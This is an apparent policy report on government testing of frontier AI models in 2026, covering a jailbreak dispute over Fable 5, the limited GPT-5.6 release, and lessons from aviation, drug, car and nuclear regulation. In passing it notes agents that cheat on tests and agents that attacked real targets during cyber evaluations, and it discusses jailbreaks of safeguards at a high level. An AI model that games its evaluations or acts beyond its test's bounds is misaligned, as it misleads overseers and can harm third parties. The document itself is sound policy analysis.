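CAISI's testing had a clearer role in what followed. Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", though CAISI has not published its view. If the researchers meant the old safeguards too, as the wording suggests, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of protections that the department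 had just treated as inadequate.

The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws. The filter therefore seems to have done more to end the dispute than to improve safety.

The government allowed a set of American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic disabled it.

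Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide technical staff to work beside the evaluators and a significant amount of computing power. These promises may matter more than the filter, because CAISI is short of staff and computing power. The company also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

The dispute also showed that developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting one, and Anthropic's proposal asks four questions:

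- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could somebody else obtain it?

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question. A shared scale would help officials decide whether a finding calls for a repair or a shutdown. But developers have an interest in low scores for findings about their own models, so CAISI or AISI would be a better judge of individual cases.

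### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

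A source told Axios that officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* partly supports the comparison. It reports that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, that version found bugs and parts of an attack but did not build a complete attack on its own.

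OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that access would go to 20 partners, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government was approving them one at a time. OpenAI said publicly that it didn't want this to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from security teams and everyone else.

CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

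The government wanted the limited release so that it could test the model, which means CAISI's work probably did more to end the restriction than to cause it. Even its role in ending the restriction is uncertain, because Altman had said before the preview that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", which is what happened. No published finding explains why GPT-5.6 was ready for general release on 9 July but not on 26 June.

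A White House official rejected the phrase "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This accurately describes the law. Fortune (2026) contrasted OpenAI, which described its limits as voluntary, with Anthropic, which had no choice.

It is less convincing as a description of what happened. Lutnick had spoken to Altman on 24 June, and a source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved the model". Twelve days earlier, his department had forced OpenAI's main competitor to disable its newest models. OpenAI was already working with the administration on the launch before that directive, so fear of a similar order can't explain all of its cooperation, but the directive must have made refusing look riskier.

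### Who gets a new model first

CNBC's sources said that by mid-July the administration was also choosing the early users of other new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had previously chosen its own early users through Glasswing, and OpenAI had done so through a similar programme called Daybreak. Quartz (2026), also relying on CNBC, described a new government programme called Gold Eagle, under which a central body would have to approve each partner. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, as Constantin noted, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

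There is good evidence that the government influences which partners get access. It includes Altman's remark about GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's statement on 30 June that it was coordinating with the government to give more Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5. The evidence that officials make the final decision on every partner is weaker because it comes from unnamed people.

A capability evaluation may show that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular bank or hospital should have it. That depends on the organisation's own security and on how much damage an attack on it would do.

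David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, criticised the restrictions because he thought they would weaken the United States in its race with other countries, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objected that the administration's control over standards, early access and release dates amounted to licensing, and feared how a president with a history of retaliating against enemies would use that control. Clear rules and independent oversight would address much of the think tank's objection but not Sacks's, since he opposes the restrictions themselves.

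### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Until spring 2026, CAISI regularly published assessments of Chinese models, most recently of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, but very little about American ones.

On 9 June, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials. CAISI was expected to continue testing and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story.

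The reported reason was growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons. There may also have been a dispute over responsibilities, since some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The security argument for secrecy is strong for some findings. A report on an unrepaired flaw shows attackers where to look, and a detailed account of a biological test could help someone build a weapon. The argument is much weaker for general scores. OpenAI published GPT-5.6's hacking results itself, and in July the AI Security Institute said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were two of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Attackers could read both, so keeping CAISI's scores secret mainly deprived the public of a second assessment.

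The Fable 5 dispute began three days after the halt was reported. An independent assessment of the safeguards would have been especially useful then, but the public had to rely on Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June (Budd, 2026). He argued that publishing findings helps later researchers and makes companies better able to monitor frontier AI. He accepted that adversaries might steal American technology, and asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would let it withhold dangerous details.

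The complaints soon went beyond CAISI. Whitford (2026) reported on 8 July in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that technology companies and policy groups were worried about how little the government revealed, and that the civilian and intelligence agencies seemed poorly coordinated. In October the Federation of American Scientists argued that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions, without evidence that others can verify.

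CAISI has since resumed publishing some of its work, starting with the July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and guidance on preparing for incidents. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much a model helps people with a task.

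No report on the list since the halt is mainly about an American model, though American models still appear as comparisons in assessments of Chinese ones. Because CAISI had rarely written about American models before June, the instruction may have changed its output less than the headlines suggested. But it does show that the White House can stop the centre from publishing.

Outsiders could not have detected the pause from the publication dates, because the 11-week gap between the reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 was shorter than the 20-week gap between those on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro. They learned of the instruction only because someone told a reporter. CAISI could prevent this confusion by listing each evaluation when it finishes and marking the results as published, delayed or classified.

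### "Tested by government" does not mean "judged safe"

CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent mainly to understand the system, and attacked the product after its release. At launch, OpenAI could truthfully have said that the US government had already examined the product, even though it apparently still contained both flaws.

American and British testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but the Commerce Department still took the model off the market three days after the launch. The testing did not amount to approval, and the withdrawal does not show that the testers had judged the model unsafe. The White House expressly denied giving permission for GPT-5.6, so customers can't treat the end of the restriction on that model as government certification.

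"Tested by government" means that officials had some access to some version of the model. To judge its safety, a customer would also need to know what the testers looked for, what they found and whether they retested the model after the developer fixed any problems. Retesting is particularly useful because it is better evidence that a fix worked than the developer's word alone. AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's improved safeguards, and CAISI tested Anthropic's new filter.

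A repaired flaw is easier to document than a changed decision because testers can run the same attack before and after the repair. If the attack worked half the time before and fails in every one of many attempts afterwards, the repair is the likely reason. Nobody can observe how the launch of GPT-5.6 would have gone if the government had made no request. OpenAI also had its own reason for caution, saying it was releasing the model in phases partly because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use it.

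Developers and the White House both have reasons to be more open about fixes than about delays. A developer looks competent when it fixes a flaw within a day, but admitting that a government finding delayed its launch would suggest that it had nearly released a dangerous model. The White House insists that it doesn't control releases, and acknowledging a delay could undermine that claim.

A developer that gets a bad result before announcing a launch date can wait a month without telling anyone, so some changed decisions may leave no public trace. VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which suggests that such cases exist. The public record therefore probably contains a much larger share of the small fixes than of the changed launches.

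An institute could close part of this gap by recording the developer's planned release date, intended users and safeguards before it starts testing. Some months after the launch, when the plan would have little commercial value, the institute could publish it alongside what the developer did. The comparison wouldn't prove that the test caused every difference, but it would reveal delays that outsiders can't currently see.

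## Lessons from aircraft, drugs, cars and nuclear plants

AISI and CAISI can only tell a developer what they have found, but some older safety agencies can keep a product off the market. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an approval system like the one for medicines (Shibu, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026). Three months earlier, the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

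The four American agencies that people cite most often are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They work very differently from one another.

| | Aircraft (FAA) | Drugs (FDA) | Cars (NHTSA) | Nuclear plants (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The manufacturer, with FAA staff joining some | The company, in trials on people | The manufacturer; NHTSA tests a sample of cars on sale | The applicant and its suppliers |
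| Who pays | The manufacturer for tests, taxpayers for the FAA's work | The company, including a fee for the review | The manufacturer for its tests, taxpayers for NHTSA's | The applicant, including hourly fees for NRC staff |
| Who must prove what | The manufacturer shows that the design meets the rules | The company shows that the drug is safe and effective | The manufacturer declares that the car meets the standards | The applicant shows that the plant protects the public |
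| Length of review | 5 to 9 years for a new type | A target of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | None before sale | Several years |
| Can the state block release? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, at more than one stage |
| After release | Ordered repairs, grounding | New warnings, withdrawal | Crash ratings, recalls | Resident inspectors, shutdown orders |

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

A civil aircraft cannot legally fly in the United States without an airworthiness certificate. The National Academies trace this rule to a 1926 law that set up an aeronautics branch in the Commerce Department, where CAISI is today.

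A manufacturer first needs a type certificate, which approves the design. The FAA reviews the design and the company's test plan before ground and flight tests. The company must show that the aircraft meets each rule, and the FAA must confirm this. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, which end with the type certificate and a production certificate. According to the FAA, certifying a new type takes five to nine years, and certifying an amended version of an existing type takes three to five. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists.

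Even that many people can't check everything, so the law lets the FAA delegate work to the manufacturer's staff. The agency now authorises a unit inside the company, and that unit selects employees to act for the FAA, although the company still manages them. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself.

The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, is the best-known failure of this system. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings repeatedly triggered it, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

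The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the FAA missed the danger. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA approved of the plan. In March 2016 Boeing's managers gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later, the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who approved this didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator. Federal guidelines assumed four seconds, but no rule required Boeing to share the result.

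By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 certification tasks to Boeing, up from 28 of 87 in 2013. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of responding employees who represented the FAA said they perceived "undue pressure".

The inquiries disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. Democratic staff wrote the House report, which called the whole regulatory system fundamentally flawed, and the committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), which the Transportation Secretary appointed, judged the system effective. Experts told the committee that treating the MAX as a completely new type would not have made the plane safer. The international panel behind the Joint Authorities Technical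 Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) thought that extensive delegation could be safe with adequate oversight, but that the FAA had too few experienced engineers and knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

The international panel's account fits the evidence best. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. More officials following the same process might also have missed the problem.

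Writers on AI have mostly used the Boeing 737 MAX case to argue against relying on developers. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) calls it a failure of self-regulation, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that AI auditors must be genuinely independent third parties. Independence is necessary, but the FAA was legally independent of Boeing and still missed the danger of MCAS. An AI tester also needs staff who can recognise what a developer has left out and a right to see the developer's own worst results, neither of which a few weeks of access to the model can adequately replace.

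The MAX also shows the risk of changes made after a review. The FAA's rule for updated aircraft focuses on the parts that changed and the areas they affect. The international panel found that this worked for separate changes but missed their combined effects. AI developers update models far more often, sometimes under the same name. AISI found that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network that the earlier one had failed to complete. Retesting only the part that a developer says it changed would be even riskier for AI, because further training can change abilities unintentionally.

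Congress tightened the rules in December 2020, and in 2022 the FAA required companies to investigate and report interference with employees who act on the agency's behalf. But thorough checks are slow. The FAA certified the larger 737 MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it, according to Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Boeing (2026) counted almost 1,000 test flights. The FAA plans to make certification faster and cheaper by reducing exemptions and special conditions, as Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports. If AI models had to wait as long as a typical new aircraft, officials would now be finishing checks on a model from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

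### Drug trials, fees and deadlines

A company that wants to sell a new drug has to prove to the FDA that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. Before first testing it on people, the company usually has to send the agency its plans and wait 30 days, during which officials can block the trial. Trials typically begin with a few dozen volunteers and grow to hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA then examines the data, often reanalysing it, and can inspect the trial sites.

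AISI runs its own tests on the developer's model, while the FDA relies on trials run by the company. Making AI developers prove that their models are safe would save public money and make it harder for them to benefit from a tester's lack of time. But the FDA can rely on company trials because there are accepted rules for designing them and officials can see the underlying records. An AI developer could choose easy tests or stop after ten failed attacks, and officials would have no comparable rules for recognising that the evidence was weak.

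Drug approval also shows why it matters what happens when a review deadline passes. Until 1962 an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and Congress then barred new drugs from sale until the FDA approved them. The 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 gives officials less power than Kelsey had, because they can't restart the review period and the developer can release the model whatever they find.

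By the 1980s, companies and patients were complaining that drug reviews took too long. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted targets for review times. It now aims to decide 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of priority ones within six. For a drug with a new active substance, these periods begin after a 60-day initial check. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, so three such fees would exceed CAISI's yearly appropriation.

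Congress's General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.1 per cent in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 per cent in the eight years after. Both rates are based on few withdrawals, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

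The deadlines may have had a clearer effect. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs just before its deadlines, and that those drugs were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data, and the researchers had to correct some of it. Drugs with ambiguous evidence may also take longer to review, so more of them would be approved near the deadline and have safety problems later even if reviewers didn't rush. The study is a reason to worry about deadlines, but it doesn't prove that they made drugs less safe.

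An AI institute could copy the FDA's drug fees more safely than its review deadlines. A developer that pays a fixed fee set by law before testing has less influence than one that donates computing power it can later withdraw. Fees still allow some influence, because Congress renews the drug fees every five years after the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. Deadlines are riskier to copy because a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its target, whereas an AI model goes on sale even if the tester hasn't finished.

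### Cars that go on sale before the government tests them

A carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards and can sell them without waiting for NHTSA's approval. The agency buys some of the cars from dealers and tests whether they comply. It runs separate crash tests and publishes ratings of up to five stars, and a car can earn a higher rating by doing better than the law requires. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, though carmakers start most recalls themselves. The manufacturer has to notify owners and fix the defect for free.

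CAISI already tests Chinese open-weight models in much the same way, using the versions anyone can get and publishing the results. This doesn't depend on the developer for access or delay the launch. AISI could also publish scores that buyers could compare, as they do with crash ratings, although a developer might then train its models for the published tests.

ABC News contrasts NHTSA's crash tests with the "tremendous self-policing" that Trump asked of AI companies in September 2026 as part of a voluntary safety pact. The administration hasn't explained how it will monitor the companies. The pact is much weaker than self-certification for cars. A carmaker certifies that its cars meet a detailed public standard, such as a limit on the forces on a dummy's head in a crash, and faces penalties if the certification is false. No equivalent federal standard limits how much help a model may give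 with a cyber attack.

Recalls suit closed models well. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million American cars over weaknesses in its driver-assistance system and sent most of them a software update to fix the problem. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer even faster. But after further crashes, NHTSA opened an investigation in April 2024 into whether Tesla's update had worked. An AI institute would likewise have to test the replacement model.

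Recalling an open-weight model would do almost nothing. NHTSA can identify most car owners through registration records, but nobody has a list of everyone who copied a model, and people who want to misuse it would be especially unlikely to delete it. Car regulators accept that some defects will appear on the road because manufacturers can usually fix them before most owners are harmed. That assumption fits open-weight models poorly, because attackers can keep their copies permanently.

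### Nuclear licences in stages

Traditionally a power company needed one licence to build a nuclear plant and another to run it. This let officials reject a bad design before construction, but a company could spend billions and then fail to get the second licence. Since 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also offered a combined licence for both stages, and has let designers get a standard reactor design certified before anyone orders it.

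NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a design certificate at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. The company said it had spent over $500 million and two million hours of work on the application. By then it wanted to sell a more powerful version, which the NRC approved in May 2025. An AI developer could likewise want to release a more capable model within weeks of submitting one for approval.

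Licensing is only part of the reason that nuclear plants are slow and expensive to build. The combined licence for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about four years, but the first reactor entered service eleven years after that, and the project cost more than $30 billion. These figures are weak evidence about what a staged licence would cost an AI company, because testing a model involves no construction.

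The stages of review may be more useful to copy than its length. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI internally, notes that a company needs permission from the NRC before it builds or operates even a test reactor. The FAA must also approve an experimental aircraft's first flights, and it confines them to a designated area. For AI, checks before a large training run and before internal use would cover the period that tests just before release miss. Limits on where testing may take place would also be useful if they applied to institutes as well as developers, because agents have attacked real targets during cyber tests by both AISI and Anthropic.

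*AI Behind Closed Doors* leaves aircraft and reactors out of its main comparison because their accidents tend to be more localised. It uses dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides instead, which can spread widely and are hard to clean up. That seems right for open-weight models and for agents that can copy themselves, because inspectors may not be able to locate every copy, as they can with a reactor.

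### Agreeing on how much risk is acceptable

The older agencies also have measures of danger that don't exist for AI. Under FAA guidance, a failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The NRC's benchmark for serious core damage is once per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Drug reviewers have no single number, but they can compare deaths and side effects between patients who took the drug and patients who didn't.

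Test flights would take too long to verify the aircraft target. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without one, or about 340 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If one sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. MCAS used only one sensor, so it lacked this protection.

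This calculation doesn't work well for an AI model, because engineers can't divide it into parts with known failure rates. Safeguards aren't reliably independent either, since a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the filter. The remaining option is direct testing, but AISI allows only about ten attempts at its longest hacking exercises. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, cites aviation's software standards as proof that verifiable safety thresholds are possible for very complex systems. But it acknowledges that conventional code is deterministic, while neural networks draw statistical inferences. Aviation therefore shows that a threshold is useful, but helps little in measuring whether a frontier model meets one.

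Supporters of approval for AI think governments can develop the missing methods. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme modelled on aircraft certification and drug trials, and lists what governments should do before applying it to frontier models. Daniel Carpenter, who led the study of drug deadlines, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are so uncertain. A drug application covers a particular substance, dose and use. A frontier model may be harmless in one company's app and dangerous in another's that gives it a command line and a week to work, so officials would have to decide which combinations of model and app their approval covered.

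## Should access be compulsory, and should a government be able to delay a release?

Many proposals for compulsory testing would not require officials to approve models, so officials would not have to decide what an approval covers. A law could require developers to report their own tests, or let officials run tests themselves, without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

### Four different powers

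| Option | If the developer refuses | If the model tests badly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | No legal penalty | The developer decides what to do | AISI and CAISI today |
| Duty to report tests | A fine | The developer decides, but cannot lawfully hide the result | California's SB 53 |
| Duty to give access | A fine or a ban on release | The developer decides, but officials know | The Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
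| Power to delay or block | A fine or a ban on release | The government can stop the launch | Anthropic's 2026 proposals |

Supporters of voluntary access think companies have their own reasons to cooperate. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." Developers have given testers unprotected models and filter scores without being legally required to. But the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines, if the criteria cover too few models or if the review is too short.

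Under a reporting law, developers do the testing themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that sharing detailed risk analyses with the public "would improve the quality of societal oversight". California's SB 53, signed in 2025, already makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. A government needs few officials to run such a law, but a company can comply by running an easy test and reporting the result truthfully.

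The case for compulsory access is that officials need to see a model even when the company doesn't want them to. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that "it seems really important for us to know what's going on with them". He was arguing for a stronger CAISI, not for compulsion, but his reason applies equally to companies that refuse access.

Supporters of a power to block releases think it isn't enough for a government to know that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for "regulatory authority with teeth", including a power to stop or discourage the release of models that could well cause a catastrophe. It also warns against overly broad regulatory power.

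### The proposals in the United States

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar a company from deploying an advanced model unless it took part. The department could ask for the code, training data and weights. A company that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day.

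The ban would apply to companies that refuse to take part, not to models that test badly. The bill would therefore make access compulsory, with a very heavy penalty for refusal, although the department would also have to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it could miss a dangerous model whose abilities came from better algorithms rather than more computation.

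The draft Great American AI Act would require private auditors to audit the leading developers every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). CAISI would move out of NIST but stay within the Commerce Department, and it would license the auditors. Developers would not have to follow the auditors' advice. An audit every six months can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but many models would launch between audits.

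In return, the draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reports that a safety group complained the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a framework that would require developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency "with the authority to act" on them (Anthropic, 2026). Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. Each would also hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it, under a rating and assignment system meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue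 and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier, and the evaluator in that proposal could not block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out this difference. It also notes that nobody has yet built most of what OpenAI's proposal would need, including the thresholds and the bodies that would assess models.

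Amodei's November outline extends the June framework to models that are still inside the company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes most of its mechanisms:

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
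- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access, as bank examiners do.
- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- A qualified agency would stop models that reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security measures.

The wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict the company's use of the model in its own research, rather than delay public release. It is meant to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human oversight. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

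Hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan was not well received outside Anthropic.

The existing bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. It would still need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

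### Britain's unfinished promise

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to make the companies' voluntary agreements with AISI legally binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Two years later the agreements are still voluntary, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that making them binding would take legislation. The Commons business committee has asked for a law on frontier AI, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) reports that calls for regulation are growing louder.

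Parliament could pass a statute protecting AISI's mandate and independence from the next reorganisation without any company's agreement. It could also require access as a condition of selling a model in Britain, but American developers could respond by launching there late or not at all. When the White House asked companies to withhold models from AISI in September 2026, such a requirement would have forced them to choose between the British market and their own government. Protecting the institute by statute therefore looks more dependable than making access compulsory.

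### The White House's alternative

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
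2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer goes further than a test before release because it also covers training. But the accord gives no government body a right to test anything and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

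Ten days later, on 9 October, Trump's new task force took a firmer tone, saying that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. It's unclear what law, if any, would make a company comply. Even with a binding duty, officials would learn only about incidents that had already happened and that the developer had noticed.

Axios reported in December that Sacks also attacked Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was seeking rules that would suit it.

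### Whether the tests can support a veto

Dean Ball opposed safety standards for frontier models in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, because he doubted that policymakers could design them. He concedes, though, that the public now relies mostly on faith in AI companies.

AISI's record partly supports him. If an agency had cleared Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model failed to complete the Cooling Tower network, it would have been wrong by mid-May to apply that clearance to the newer checkpoint.

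But that error mainly affects whether an agency can certify a model as safe, and matters less for whether it can stop a dangerous one. If a model fails at an attack ten times, that is only weak evidence that it is safe, but a single genuine success proves that it can carry out the attack. A law could therefore let officials delay a model because of something they saw it do, without requiring them to declare other models safe.

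False alarms are still possible, because agents cheat on tests and a test copy may lack the real product's protections. Officials also need a comparison with existing models, as the dispute over Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 showed. Before any order takes effect, testers should have to check the full record of the test run and repeat the test on the best model already available.

### Whether the agencies are large enough

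Even the FAA, which has far more specialists than CAISI or the EU AI Office, missed the danger in the 737 MAX. If Congress gave CAISI a veto now, its few dozen staff would probably clear models they had hardly examined or delay models because they were busy.

The usual proposal for easing the shortage of specialists is to license private testers, and both the Great American draft and Amodei's outline include this. Licensing would add people quickly, but they would still need supervision and, for weapons work, security clearances. Anthropic's idea of assigning evaluators would do more to reduce leniency than to relieve the shortage.

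The four options differ greatly in how many people they need. A reporting duty needs a few officials to read documents. Compulsory access could start with the tests CAISI already runs. A veto also needs lawyers, people to handle appeals and enough testers to repeat a disputed result before the deadline. These differences are a good reason to introduce the powers in stages, and to make the veto depend on funding already received.

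### Rivals and open-weight models

A delayed American model may give a Chinese competitor time to catch up. The best evidence is the measured gap in hacking ability between closed and open-weight models, roughly four to seven months. A 30-day delay would use up a seventh to a quarter of that gap, and a 90-day delay about 40 to 75 per cent.

If every model reaches the public 30 days late, the company stays 30 days behind its own schedule, and the delay doesn't grow. A wait before using each model in research can accumulate, because work on the next model starts later too. If a company needs four months to build each model and can't start without the last one, a 75-day wait would stretch the cycle to about six and a half months, and the company would produce fewer than two generations a year instead of three. Real projects overlap, so the effect would be smaller, but Amodei's proposal is meant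 to slow this cycle.

According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, such as chip controls. That is plausible for a one-month delay but much less certain for repeated three-month delays. No American law would stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights abroad, so a delay mostly gives defenders time to repair their systems before a similar open model is released.

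Competition among American companies is an argument for compulsion. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies seldom trail one another by more than a few months. A careful company that delays voluntarily loses time to its competitors, whereas a law would impose the same delay on them.

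### Whether large companies would gain

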